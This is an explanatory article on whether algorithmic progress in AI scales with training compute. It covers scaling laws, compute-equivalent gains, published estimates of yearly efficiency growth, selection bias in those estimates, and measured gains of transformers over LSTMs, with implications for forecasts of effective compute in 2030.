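# Does algorithmic progress in AI grow with training scale, and what does that mean for effective compute in 2030?

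## What is effective compute, and when is an algorithm's gain a fixed multiplier?

Effective compute measures the size of an AI training run, adjusted for the quality of the training method. It equals the raw computation used in the run multiplied by a factor for better algorithms and data. If one unit of computation now achieves what took ten units some years ago, effective compute is ten times raw compute. Forecasters use the measure because it combines bigger computers and better methods into a single number that they can project forward.

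The projection needs an assumption about how the factor grows. One common choice is to assume that it rises at a steady rate per year, regardless of how fast compute grows. Another possibility is that it rises because training runs and research experiments get larger, in which case slower compute growth would also slow the factor's growth.

### Training runs, loss and scaling laws

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During a training run, the model receives text as tokens, each a word or part of a word, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that came next in the text.

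A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train it. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give a rule of thumb of about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Two are the multiplication and addition that each parameter takes part in when the model makes a prediction, and the other four come from the pass back through the network that calculates the adjustments to the parameters. DeepMind's 2022 model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

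Loss measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token, averaged over all tokens. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in ten would have a loss of 2.3, and one that always gave it one in five would have a loss of 1.6.

No model can bring the loss to zero, because text is not fully predictable. After "she ordered a cup of", both "tea" and "coffee" are reasonable, and no amount of computation can determine which one the writer chose. The lowest loss a model could reach is called the irreducible loss, which Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, interpreted as the entropy of natural text. It varies between bodies of text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated it at 1.69 for theirs, while Gundlach, Fogelson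 and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, used 1.9. More compute or better methods can lower only the rest of the loss, called the reducible loss.

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how fast it responds. In its simplest form, with C for training compute and E for the irreducible loss, it reads:

loss = E + a × C^(−k)

Subtracting E from both sides and taking logarithms gives log(loss − E) = log a − k × log C. On a log-log plot, where each step along an axis multiplies by ten, reducible loss therefore falls along a straight line whose height depends on a and whose steepness is k, the scaling exponent.

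The exponents are small, so progress through compute alone requires a lot of it. Gundlach and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.093 for a modern transformer, the network design behind current language models. At that exponent, halving the reducible loss takes about 1,700 times more compute. Hoffmann and colleagues' fit, which used different data and a different way of splitting text into tokens, has an exponent of 0.154, at which halving the loss takes about 90 times more compute. A small error in an exponent therefore leads to a large error in the compute extrapolated from it. Even when a scaling law fits well, it can summarise what happens without giving a complete causal mechanism, as Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence*.

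The formula also assumes that the developer uses the compute well. A fixed budget can go to a large model trained on little text or a smaller one trained on more. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models to find the best split, and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. They tested this with Chinchilla, which used the same compute budget as an earlier model, Gopher, but had a quarter of the parameters and about four times the data. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher across a large range of tasks. For effective compute, this counts as a better algorithm, because "algorithm" here covers everything about training except the amount of computation: the network design, the optimiser, the split between parameters and data, and often the choice of data.

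### From a better method to effective compute

Saying that a new method lowers the loss by 0.05 tells a forecaster little. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed expressing improvements in units of training compute instead, and called the result the compute-equivalent gain. It is the compute the old method would need to match the performance of a model trained with the new method, divided by the compute used to train that model, with both methods using their compute as efficiently as they can.

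Suppose a developer trains a model with a new method and 10^24 FLOP, and the old method would need 5 × 10^24 FLOP to reach the same loss. The new method's gain is 5. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, explains effective compute as training compute times the gain. Here that is 5 × 10^24 FLOP, the compute the old method would have needed. Effective compute therefore has meaning only relative to a specified old method, called the reference algorithm. It is undefined if the reference algorithm stops improving before it reaches that loss, because no amount of compute would be enough.

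Now suppose the developer's next run uses 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times as much. Its effective compute is 5 × 10^26 FLOP only if the gain is still 5 at that scale, which the definition doesn't guarantee. Davidson and colleagues noted that some techniques help large models more than small ones, but they did not try to quantify the effect and calculated each gain at whatever scale the original experiment had used. Gundlach and colleagues replace the single number with a gain function, which gives the gain at every level of training compute.

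### Parallel lines and diverging lines

The two scaling laws determine the shape of the gain function. Let the reducible loss be a1 × C^(−k1) for the old method and a2 × C^(−k2) for the new one. Both methods predict the same text, so their irreducible loss is the same and drops out of the comparison.

Give the old method compute C. The new method matches it with some other amount, C_new, at which the two reducible losses are equal:

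a2 × C_new^(−k2) = a1 × C^(−k1)

Solving for C_new gives (a2/a1)^(1/k2) × C^(k1/k2). The gain is C divided by C_new, which is:

gain = (a1/a2)^(1/k2) × C^(1 − k1/k2)

The gain depends on scale only through the exponent 1 − k1/k2. If the two methods have equal scaling exponents, this exponent is zero, so the gain is the same at every C and the innovation is called scale-invariant. On the log-log plot, the new line is then parallel to the old one, a constant horizontal distance away.

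If both exponents are 0.10 and the old method's reducible loss is 7.2% higher than the new method's at every scale, the gain is 1.072 to the tenth power, or about 2. The new method therefore needs about half the compute at every scale, even though the difference in loss is hard to see on a graph. Muon, a recent replacement for the standard optimiser, also appears to give a fixed multiplier. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) cite work reporting a 40% efficiency gain for Muon across scales. They add that improvements to the constant are more common than improvements to the exponent.

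If the new line is steeper, k2 exceeds k1 and the gain grows with compute, so the innovation is scale-dependent. For example, if k1 = 0.08, k2 = 0.10, and the two methods perform equally well at 10^18 FLOP, the gain is C^0.2, where C is the old method's compute in units of 10^18 FLOP. An old-method run of 10^23 FLOP is 100,000 units, and 100,000^0.2 is 10, so the new method should need only 10^22 FLOP to match it. With the loss scaled so that both constants are 1, the old method's loss is 100,000^(−0.08) and the new method's is 10,000^(−0.10), which are both about 0.40.

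The table puts the two cases side by side for runs that use the new method.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Equal exponents: gain | Equal exponents: effective compute | Steeper new line: gain | Steeper new line: effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 2 | 2 × 10^18 | 1 | 10^18 |
| 10^22 | 2 | 2 × 10^22 | 10 | 10^23 |
| 10^26 | 2 | 2 × 10^26 | 100 | 10^28 |

At 10^18 FLOP, the scale-invariant method looks better than the steeper one, whose gain grows with training compute. At 10^26 FLOP, the scale-invariant method's gain is one-fiftieth of the steeper method's. Below 10^18 FLOP, the steeper method is worse than the method it eventually replaces.

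In the formula above, C is the old method's compute, following Gundlach and colleagues. Davidson and colleagues use the new method's compute, as the table does, which changes the exponent to k2/k1 − 1. In the example, the exponent is 0.20 under the first convention and 0.25 under the second. Both describe the same pair of lines, but anyone who combines an exponent from one paper with a compute level from the other will get the wrong gain.

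Modest differences in slope produce large differences in gain over the range of compute used in AI training. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) uses a hypothetical method with a gain of 2 at 10^15 FLOP and 1,000 at 10^25. This requires an exponent of only about 0.27 in the gain function, close to that of the previous example. Forethought also points out that if a researcher somehow knew a method was scale-invariant, one test at one scale would establish its gain at every scale. A scale-dependent method needs tests at many scales, and few people can afford tests at the scales of most interest.

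Unlike a fixed multiplier, a gain that grows with scale can also look like continuing algorithmic progress when the algorithm hasn't changed. If a developer adopts the steeper method once, finds no further improvements, and quadruples its training compute every year, its gain over the old method grows by a factor of 4^0.25, or about 1.4, each year. An outside observer with a list of models and dates would record steady algorithmic progress of about 40% a year. If the developer only doubled its compute each year, the observer would record about 19%.

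Statistical estimates of progress often assume that an algorithm's gain doesn't grow with scale. In the main model of *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) make the multiplier depend only on the calendar year, though they acknowledge that innovations could change the exponents instead and test some models of that kind. Which description fits better is an empirical question. The leading candidate for a large gain that grows with scale is the transformer, compared with the network design it displaced.

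The exponent formula assumes that both methods follow straight lines over the whole range, which real methods may not do. For example, Gundlach and colleagues calculate that switching from the data allocation recommended by Kaplan and colleagues to the one recommended by Hoffmann and colleagues gives a gain that first shrinks with scale and later grows.

### Training scale and experiment compute

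So far, "compute" has meant the compute used in the training run that applies a method. Developers also use compute to find methods, and people who say that "algorithmic progress depends on compute" may mean either kind of compute.

Training compute and experiment compute are separate budgets. Epoch AI distinguishes the final training run, which produces the model a company releases, from the experimental or "derisking" runs that prepare for it. It estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final runs behind released models. The rest paid for scaling experiments, basic research, synthetic data and other work. Experiment compute is the part of this spending used to test ideas.

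The claim about training scale is that the same method gives a larger gain in a larger training run. The claim about experiment compute is that researchers find improvements sooner when they have more compute for tests. Neither claim implies the other. For example, someone could work out with pencil and paper a method whose gain grows with training compute, however little compute the lab used for experiments.

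The reverse case has a worked-out model. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, write effective compute as A × C, where A is a single algorithmic multiplier that applies at every training scale. All gains in this model are scale-invariant. Yet A depends on compute, because its rate of increase depends on experiment compute E:

rate of increase of A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

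Here λ measures how strongly extra experiment compute speeds up the search, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. If E keeps growing at a constant rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If λ and β are equal, algorithms improve fourfold every year when experiment compute quadruples every year, and twofold when it doubles. The model leaves out the labour of human and AI researchers, a contestable simplification that Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge.

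The two claims have different implications when only one compute budget is capped. Suppose a government limits the size of final training runs but does not restrict experiments. If only the discovery claim is true, the multiplier keeps rising as before. If gains depend on training scale, known methods stop becoming more valuable at the cap, and further progress has to come from new methods that help at that size. If experiment compute instead stays flat while final runs keep growing, known scale-dependent methods keep gaining value, but in the model of Whitfill and colleagues, new improvements arrive at a declining rate.

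The two claims can both be true and reinforce each other. A method with a steeper scaling curve may look useless in a small test, as the example with the crossing at 10^18 FLOP showed, so researchers may need large experiments to notice it. The two claims are hard to distinguish using the historical record because training compute and experiment compute both grew quickly over the same years.

Either claim matters for 2030 because compute may grow more slowly than it has in the past. The OpenAI projections that Whitfill and colleagues use show its growth slowing from about 2028. If either claim is right, a forecast that lowers raw compute but keeps the algorithmic factor growing at its old yearly rate would overstate effective compute. If compute stayed on its old trend, the same assumption about algorithms could give a roughly correct forecast, but for the wrong reason.

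## How fast has algorithmic progress been estimated to be, and what do the estimates assume?

Forecasts of effective compute commonly assume that algorithmic progress multiplies it by about 3 each year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies 1.5 for cheaper hardware, 2.5 for larger investment and 3 for better algorithms, then rounds the product down to a tenfold rise in effective compute each year. Other estimates of algorithmic progress are far higher. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain AI, cites a range of 3 to 60 times a year. Over four years, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of 81 at the low end and about 13 million at the high end.

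Nearly all of these estimates are observational, meaning that researchers infer the rate from models that developers have already trained. They need each model's training compute, release date and some measure of its capability. Developers often keep the training compute secret, and most benchmarks (the standard tests of capability) become too easy within a year or two. Because the data are so thin, the choice of method strongly affects the estimate. One method tracks the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability, and the other fits a scaling law that includes a time trend.

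### Following one level of capability

In the simpler method, a researcher picks a level of capability and finds the models that reached it with less training compute than any model before them. The researcher then plots the logarithm of their training compute against their release dates and fits a line, whose slope gives the rate of progress. The method requires no theory of how capability depends on compute.

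The answer depends heavily on the performance level chosen. Ho and colleagues tried the method in an appendix to their 2024 paper, using the same dataset for two models. The compute needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, halved every 5.9 months, while the compute needed to match Megatron-LM, also from 2019, halved every 14.9 months. These rates are equivalent to yearly efficiency gains of about 4.1 and 1.7 times.

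Image recognition gives a more extreme case. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) found a halving time of 7.7 months for models that classify 60% of images correctly, and only 0.67 months at 88%. Higher accuracy generally takes more compute, so this pattern could come from gains that grow with training scale, or from a short and noisy record at the highest scores.

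*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) applied the method to language models released from 2023 to 2025. Scher measured capability with an index that averages ten benchmarks and calculated a separate rate at each of twelve capability levels. The median rate was 16 times a year, and a weighted average was about 60. After considering other evidence, Scher guessed that the rate for the following year would be 20 times, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

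The twelve rates range from 2 times a year to about 30,000. The highest is extrapolated from a record only seven months long, over which the fitted line falls by a factor of roughly 300. Such extrapolation is even less reliable when two models come out close together. GPT-5 appeared about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold gain repeated every month, the rate would be 5 to the twelfth power, or about 244 million times a year.

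A commenter on Scher's post objected that the results came mainly from Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, two models whose developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the median stayed at 16 and the weighted average fell from 57 to 44. The commenter then withdrew that claim, but still considered the method unreliable because its results were so scattered. The estimated rate may also be too high because developers may tune later models more closely to the benchmarks, and because later models more often reason at length before they answer, which moves some of the compute from training to use.

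Even a perfect version of this estimate would measure what Scher calls catch-up, which is how quickly the compute needed to match an earlier model's results falls. Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier because developers can train a small model on a large model's outputs (distillation), and the usual accounting leaves out the compute that went into the large model. A forecast for the largest training runs of 2030 needs the frontier rate, because there will be no larger model to distill from.

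### Fitting a scaling law with a time trend

The historical baseline for the other method comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues. They gathered results published between 2012 and 2023 for language models on three standard text datasets, two made from Wikipedia articles and the older Penn Treebank. They also evaluated 25 models themselves. About 231 models had the four pieces of information the analysis needed, which were loss on the test text, publication date, parameter count and amount of training data.

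They started from the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, which has separate terms for the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the irreducible loss, and the other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. To add algorithmic progress, Ho and colleagues replaced N and D with "effective" quantities that rise exponentially with the date, even if the actual quantities stay the same:

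effective N = N × e^(g_N × t)

effective D = D × e^(g_D × t)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date. With the same model size and amount of data, a later developer gets the loss that an earlier developer would have needed a larger model and more data to reach. Since training compute is about 6 × N × D, the growth rates of effective model size and effective data add up to the growth rate of effective compute.

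In the preferred version of the model, the exponent on data is 0.040, and the logarithm of the loss's data term falls by about 0.036 a year when the amount of data is fixed. Dividing 0.036 by 0.040 gives a growth rate of 0.90, so a year of better methods is equivalent to having 2.5 times as much data. The same calculation for parameters gives a growth rate of only 0.06. Together the rates add up to 0.96, which means the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every 8.7 months. Ho and colleagues repeated the fit on resampled data and reported a median halving time of 8.4 months, or a gain of about 2.7 times a year, which people usually round to 3.

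The split between data and parameters is much less certain than the total. Across the resampled fits, a higher rate for one tended to come with a lower rate for the other, and neither time coefficient was statistically significant on its own.

The total is also uncertain. In the version published at NeurIPS, Ho and colleagues give a 90% interval for the halving time of roughly 2 to 22 months, which is wider than in their first draft. This is equivalent to a gain of between 1.5 and 64 times per year. Over nine years, the gain would be about 30 times at the slow end of the interval and more than 10^16 times at the fast end.

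The paper's best-known estimate is a total gain of 22,000 times between 2014 and 2023. It comes from extending a halving time of 7.8 months, the median across the ten versions of the model that predicted best, over the whole period. Training compute grew about a millionfold in the same years, so effective compute grew about 22 billionfold, and compute accounts for more than half of that growth on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues call the 22,000-fold extrapolation naive. No later model in their data matched an earlier one with even 10,000 times less compute. They add that such a pair would be hard to find anyway, because researchers had no reason to use enormous amounts of compute on early methods.

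### Estimates since 2024

Loss on Wikipedia text is a narrow measure of what current models can do, so *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. It assumes that a model's capability equals k × log(training compute) + b, where k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the algorithms and data.

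They measured k using three generations of Meta's Llama models. Models within a generation share a training recipe, so differences in capability should come from compute. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. Getting the same improvement from compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, times as much compute each year. The result is very sensitive to k. Llama 2's k of 0.20 gives 4 times a year, while Llama 3.1's k of 0.12 gives 20. Including error bars, the estimates from the three generations range from 1 to 50 times a year.

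Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who worked on both of these studies, reviewed the evidence in February 2026. His best guess for algorithmic progress was 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, though he said the guess might change from one day to the next. It covers all of training, including the later stages in which developers teach a model to reason and follow instructions. Those stages have become important, but none of the earlier estimates fully captures them because there is little public data on how much compute they use. As a rough check, Ho compared GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a later OpenAI model that used the same amount of training compute and scored much higher on a broad knowledge test. That comparison gave only 2 to 5 times a year.

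*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) pools four estimates into a newer, lower figure of about 2.5 times a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. This figure mainly reflects how quickly models become cheaper to run, so it cannot directly replace the training figures. Its main input is how fast the price of reaching a fixed score on a science test with open models has fallen, after subtracting the effect of cheaper hardware. The other three inputs concern training. The lowest of them, about 9% a year, counts only the scale-independent gains in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments.

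| Source | What it measures | Central estimate (times a year) | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss on standard texts, 2012–2023 | about 3 | 1.5–64 (90%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined benchmark scores | 6 | 1–50 (across three model generations) |
| Scher, 2025 | Catch-up on benchmark scores | 20 | 2–200 (80%) |
| Anson Ho, Epoch AI, 2026 | All of training | 10 | 2–50 (80%) |
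| Tadepalli, 2026 | Mainly the cost of running models | 2.5 | 1.5–7.5 |

The intervals overlap, but this is weak confirmation because they are so wide and the quantities differ. The studies also share inputs, since Tadepalli's pool includes the 2024 estimate and Anson Ho's guess draws on most of the earlier work. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) list rates of 3, 10 and 3.5, the last of which Whitfill and colleagues derived from the length of tasks AI can complete, but still use the older figure of 3 in their own calculation. They warn that estimates of training compute for models released since 2024 are uncertain.

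### Why a time trend cannot identify new discoveries

Better data on recent models would narrow the intervals, but a more basic problem with the time trend is that newer models in the period studied were usually also larger. The improvement attributed to time could equally be due to scale.

If developers quadruple training compute every year, the reducible loss could fall by 12% a year in at least two ways. In one imaginary history, the scaling exponent stays at 0.06, and researchers make new discoveries that double efficiency each year. Effective compute then grows eightfold a year, and 8^(−0.06) is 0.88. In another, researchers make one discovery at the start, which raises the exponent from 0.06 to 0.09, and then discover nothing more. The loss falls at the same rate because 4^(−0.09) is also 0.88.

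Someone with data on only the largest model from each year cannot tell these histories apart, because exponents of 0.06 and 0.09 both fit the data perfectly. An exponent of 0.06 implies that algorithms double in efficiency every year, while 0.09 implies no new progress.

The histories differ only when compute departs from its trend. The table shows yearly growth in effective compute, measured against the original algorithm in both cases.

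| Yearly growth in training compute | New discoveries every year | One old discovery, used at larger scale |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 8 times | 8 times |
| 2 times | 4 times | 2.8 times |
| None | 2 times | None |

Real data is less uniform than this. Researchers release small models as well as large ones every year, and a small recent model can show whether new methods help without extra scale. Ho and colleagues had models spanning more than eight orders of magnitude of compute, but they still list the joint rise of algorithms and scale as a limitation. They compared about 90 versions of their model by leaving out one data point at a time and predicting it from the rest. Their preferred version, with a fixed exponent and a time trend, explained about 91% of the variation in the left-out results. Versions whose exponents differed or changed over time typically explained between 88% and 91%.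 The preferred version did better, but the margin is too small to rule out a large role for scale.

The February 2026 essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* goes further and calls the eight-month halving time mostly an artefact of the method. The statistical record alone doesn't support that either, since it fits both histories. The essay relies on experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older designs and measured their scaling directly.

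Tracking a fixed level of capability avoids part of this problem. In the second history, the compute needed for a given score would drop once, when developers adopted the discovery, and then stay flat however large the biggest training runs became. If the compute needed for that score keeps falling, that suggests newer methods or better data. The high catch-up rates since 2023 are evidence of something beyond the scaling of old discoveries, although distillation and tuning to benchmarks may account for a lot of it.

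### Selection bias

Only models that lie off the main trend could separate the effect of time from that of scale, but their sizes are not random. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that the 2024 model assumes all developers in a given year have equally good algorithms. In practice, some have better algorithms than others, and developers can test theirs in small experiments before deciding how much data and compute to use.

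Whitfill simplifies the problem by looking only at data and ignoring the irreducible loss. The logarithm of the loss is then:

log loss = constant − β × log D − β_year × t − β × ε

The last term contains ε, which is how far a developer's algorithms are above or below the average for that year. Nobody observes ε, so the researcher fits the equation without it. This is harmless unless ε is related to the amount of data, in which case the researcher will attribute some of the effect of better algorithms to data, or the reverse.

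The estimated rate of algorithmic progress is β_year divided by β, so overestimating β makes the rate too low. This happens if the developers with the best algorithms also train on the most data, because the fitted equation attributes the effect of their better algorithms to data. If developers with better algorithms instead use less data, perhaps because they can release the leading model without a larger run, data looks less useful than it is. The estimate of β is then too low and the estimated rate of progress too high.

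Whitfill simulated how large the error could be, using the actual dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 study and a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The method gave 16.5% a year when the correlation between algorithm quality and data was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. These numbers depend on how much algorithms are assumed to vary between developers, and Whitfill cautions against taking them too seriously.

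The direction of the error is hard to know. The leading companies plausibly have both the best algorithms and the largest datasets, which would make the published rate too low. Whitfill's only numerical evidence suggests the rate is too high. Experiments that hold the algorithm fixed give an exponent on data of about 0.37, while the 2024 study found about 0.04. If the experimental figure is right and nothing else changes, the growth rate is overstated by a factor of about nine. In the calculation above, the growth rate from better use of data would fall from 0.90 to about 0.10, and the yearly gain would fall from 2.5 times to 1.1 times.

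Whitfill says that correction is only a first pass, because the two exponents could differ for many reasons. Ho and colleagues had already noticed the gap and suggested that it came from the range of models in their data. Around 80% of the models with known training compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP. Over much of that range, Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law and Kaplan and colleagues' flatter one have similar slopes, so they are hard to distinguish using this data. Selection bias may therefore explain all, some or none of the gap. Anson Ho later called the objection potentially devastating for the paper.

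The 2025 benchmark study is less exposed to selection bias because Ho and colleagues measured the effect of compute within groups of models that share a recipe. They still applied a single slope to every model in every year. If newer algorithms have steeper slopes, the measured rate still combines the effects of new methods and larger scale. Ho and colleagues say progress might be faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21, but they did not have enough data to test this. Whitfill suggests that researchers might avoid selection bias by randomly assigning compute or algorithms in experiments, or by finding cases where something unrelated to the quality of a developer's algorithms changed how much compute it used.

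### The gap between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3

In a review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho raises a problem with his own estimate that training efficiency improves tenfold each year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, came out almost six years apart. At that rate, matching DeepSeek-V3 with GPT-2's training methods would take a million times DeepSeek-V3's training compute. Yet the two models are not very different in design. DeepSeek-V3 has newer versions of several components and uses only part of its network for each token, but Ho found it hard to see how such changes could add up to a factor of a million.

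Nobody can test the millionfold claim directly, because the training run would be far too large. Researchers can test the reverse, by measuring how little time or money modern methods need to match GPT-2. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reports that a small model called nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, against about $43,000 for the original. The essay attributes a factor of about 6 to cheaper hardware, which leaves a factor of about 100 over seven years, or just under 2 times a year.

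If an algorithm's gain were the same at every scale, the factor measured at GPT-2's level should also hold at DeepSeek-V3's. But the factor at GPT-2's level is a few hundred, far below the million implied by six years of progress at 10 times a year. One possible reason is that 10 times a year is too high for this period. Ho thinks progress may have sped up recently, and at 3 times a year the six-year gain would be about 700. The tests also differ, since matching GPT-2's loss or its score on simple tasks doesn't measure many of the abilities that newer training methods add.

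Ho's own explanations are better data and gains that grow with training scale. The second would explain why modern methods are worth hundreds of times more compute at GPT-2's size and far more at DeepSeek-V3's. But the switch to transformers cannot explain the gap between these two models, because GPT-2 was already a transformer.

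## How much more is the transformer worth at large scale than at small?

GPT-2 and almost all large language models since are transformers, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Before then, the usual network for text was the long short-term memory network, or LSTM. An LSTM reads one token at a time and updates a memory of fixed size, so whatever it uses from earlier text has to fit in that memory. A transformer keeps all the earlier tokens available, and its attention mechanism compares each token with every earlier one and draws information from the relevant ones. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, but the network can use a detail from hundreds of tokens back without having stored it in a small memory.

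This difference could make the transformer's advantage grow with scale. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues also trained some LSTMs on texts of 1,024 tokens. Chen and colleagues cite that work as finding that transformers benefit more from extra parameters because they exploit long contexts. A small model of either kind can still improve a lot by making better use of the last few words. After that, more of the remaining improvement depends on text further back, where the LSTM is limited by its memory.

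Transformers also process all the tokens of a training text at once, while an LSTM processes them in order. This makes large transformer runs much faster on modern chips. The compute-equivalent gain excludes this speedup because it measures the number of operations, not the time they take.

### Sorting innovations by scale

Foley, Guo and colleagues (2025) made an early attempt to sort innovations into those that help about equally at all scales and those that help mainly at large scale. Their paper, *LLM-e Guess* (later retitled *Rethinking LLM Advancement*), covered seven innovations. They put the transformer and three later changes to its design in the large-scale group. The other group contained layer normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a network within a steady range; rotary position embedding, a way to represent word order; and FlashAttention, a faster way to calculate attention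 on a graphics chip (GPU).

To check the classification, they trained small versions of GPT-2 with and without some of these techniques. In the first version of the paper, layer normalisation had a gain of about 2.3 and rotary embedding about 1.5. FlashAttention cut the training time from 330 minutes to 250, but its measured gain was below 1 because the researchers estimated compute from how busy the GPU was, and FlashAttention keeps it busier. All three together had a gain of about 3, and in the current version it is 3.48 for a model with about 50 million parameters.

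The current version also includes a model of about 110 million parameters, for which the combined gain is only 1.80. If the three techniques helped equally at all scales, roughly doubling the model's size should not have halved the gain. The drop could be noise, since the researchers stopped some runs well before the models had finished learning, and two sizes are too few to establish a trend in either direction.

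The experiments provide even less evidence about the large-scale group. Foley and colleagues properly tested only one member, multi-query attention, and found a gain of 0.91, slightly worse than no change. But multi-query attention mainly saves memory when people use a finished model. The paper itself estimates that the technique's training gain is 1 at any scale, so a poor result in a small training run is not evidence of a larger gain in a big one.

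The transformer's place in the classification therefore rests on earlier literature. In the original translation experiments, a transformer trained with 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP did about as well as a group of older networks that took 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP to train, roughly 50 times as much. Foley and colleagues used this and a similar comparison to estimate the transformer's gain at 10- to 50-fold. The older networks in the 50-fold comparison were not LSTMs, and combining several networks is a compute-intensive way to improve a score, which exaggerates the transformer's gain.

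In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, an article about the same project, Josephson (2025) estimated that innovations of the large-scale kind account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain from algorithms. The article describes the test model as having 165 million parameters, more than either model in the current paper, and acknowledges that the classification relied on the literature rather than on tests at several scales. A big gain in a big model doesn't show that the gain grew with scale unless the same two designs are compared at several sizes.

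### What the individual components are worth

Gundlach and colleagues did that after measuring what individual innovations are worth in a small model. They took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with its older equivalent, and retuned the learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment to the parameters is. They then measured how much more compute each altered model needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them could reach.

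| Older method → newer method | Gain |
|---|---|
| Normalising signals after attention → before attention | 1.87 |
| SGD, a basic optimiser → AdamW, which adapts its step size for each parameter | 1.67 |
| Fixed wave patterns for word order → rotary embedding | 1.44 |
| GeLU → SwiGLU (the function applied inside each layer) | 1.17 |
| Layer normalisation → a simpler version, RMSNorm | 1.09 |
| Different schedules for lowering the learning rate | under 1.05 |

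Most of these gains are small, and their combined effect is smaller than their product. Gundlach and colleagues built a transformer similar to the 2017 original by reverting four components at once: the normalisation, the treatment of word order, the function inside each layer and the learning-rate schedule. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient as this older one, but the measured figure was 1.33. For the change from an LSTM to a modern transformer, multiplication predicts a gain of 21.7 times, but the measured gain was 7.9 times.

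Both predictions are too high by a factor of about 2.7, so nearly all the error in the larger one comes from the four transformer components rather than the switch away from the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to cars. A Model T engine would probably perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the other parts don't suit it. Someone who swapped a modern car's parts for old ones, one at a time, would therefore overestimate how much each newer part had contributed.

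The size of this effect is uncertain because it depends on how the training runs are compared. The figures of 1.33 and 7.9 come from lines fitted through many runs. When Gundlach and colleagues compare individual runs instead, the modern transformer is 2.7 times as efficient as the older-style one and 5.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. The combined gain from the four components is then only about a quarter below the predicted 3.55.

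Either way, the measured gains at this scale are small compared with the 22,000-fold improvement that Ho and colleagues estimated up to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues add rough estimates from the literature for improvements they could not test: up to 2 times for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, 1.6 times for better ways of splitting text into tokens, and 3 times for better data. Multiplying these by 7.9 gives about 76, which leaves a factor of nearly 300 unexplained.

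### Measuring the slopes

Some of the missing factor could come from gains that grow with model size. To look for them, Gundlach and colleagues trained modern and older-style transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 11.2 million. All the models learned from the same collection of web text, in sequences of 128 tokens. The researchers put equal effort into tuning the learning rate for each design. They tuned it at four or more sizes and used the trend to set it at the rest.

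They then subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a scaling law to the best results at each level of compute. The scaling exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the older-style transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. A tenfold increase in compute therefore lowers the LSTM's reducible loss by about 14%, compared with 18.5% and 19% for the two transformers.

The small difference in slope has a large effect on compute. According to the fits, the LSTM needs about 1.5 × 10^16 FLOP to reach a loss of 5.3 and the modern transformer about 2 × 10^15, which is the 7.9-fold gap from the previous comparison. Lowering the loss from 5.3 to 4.4 takes about 100 times more compute for the LSTM but only about 27 times more for the transformer, so the gap widens to about 28-fold.

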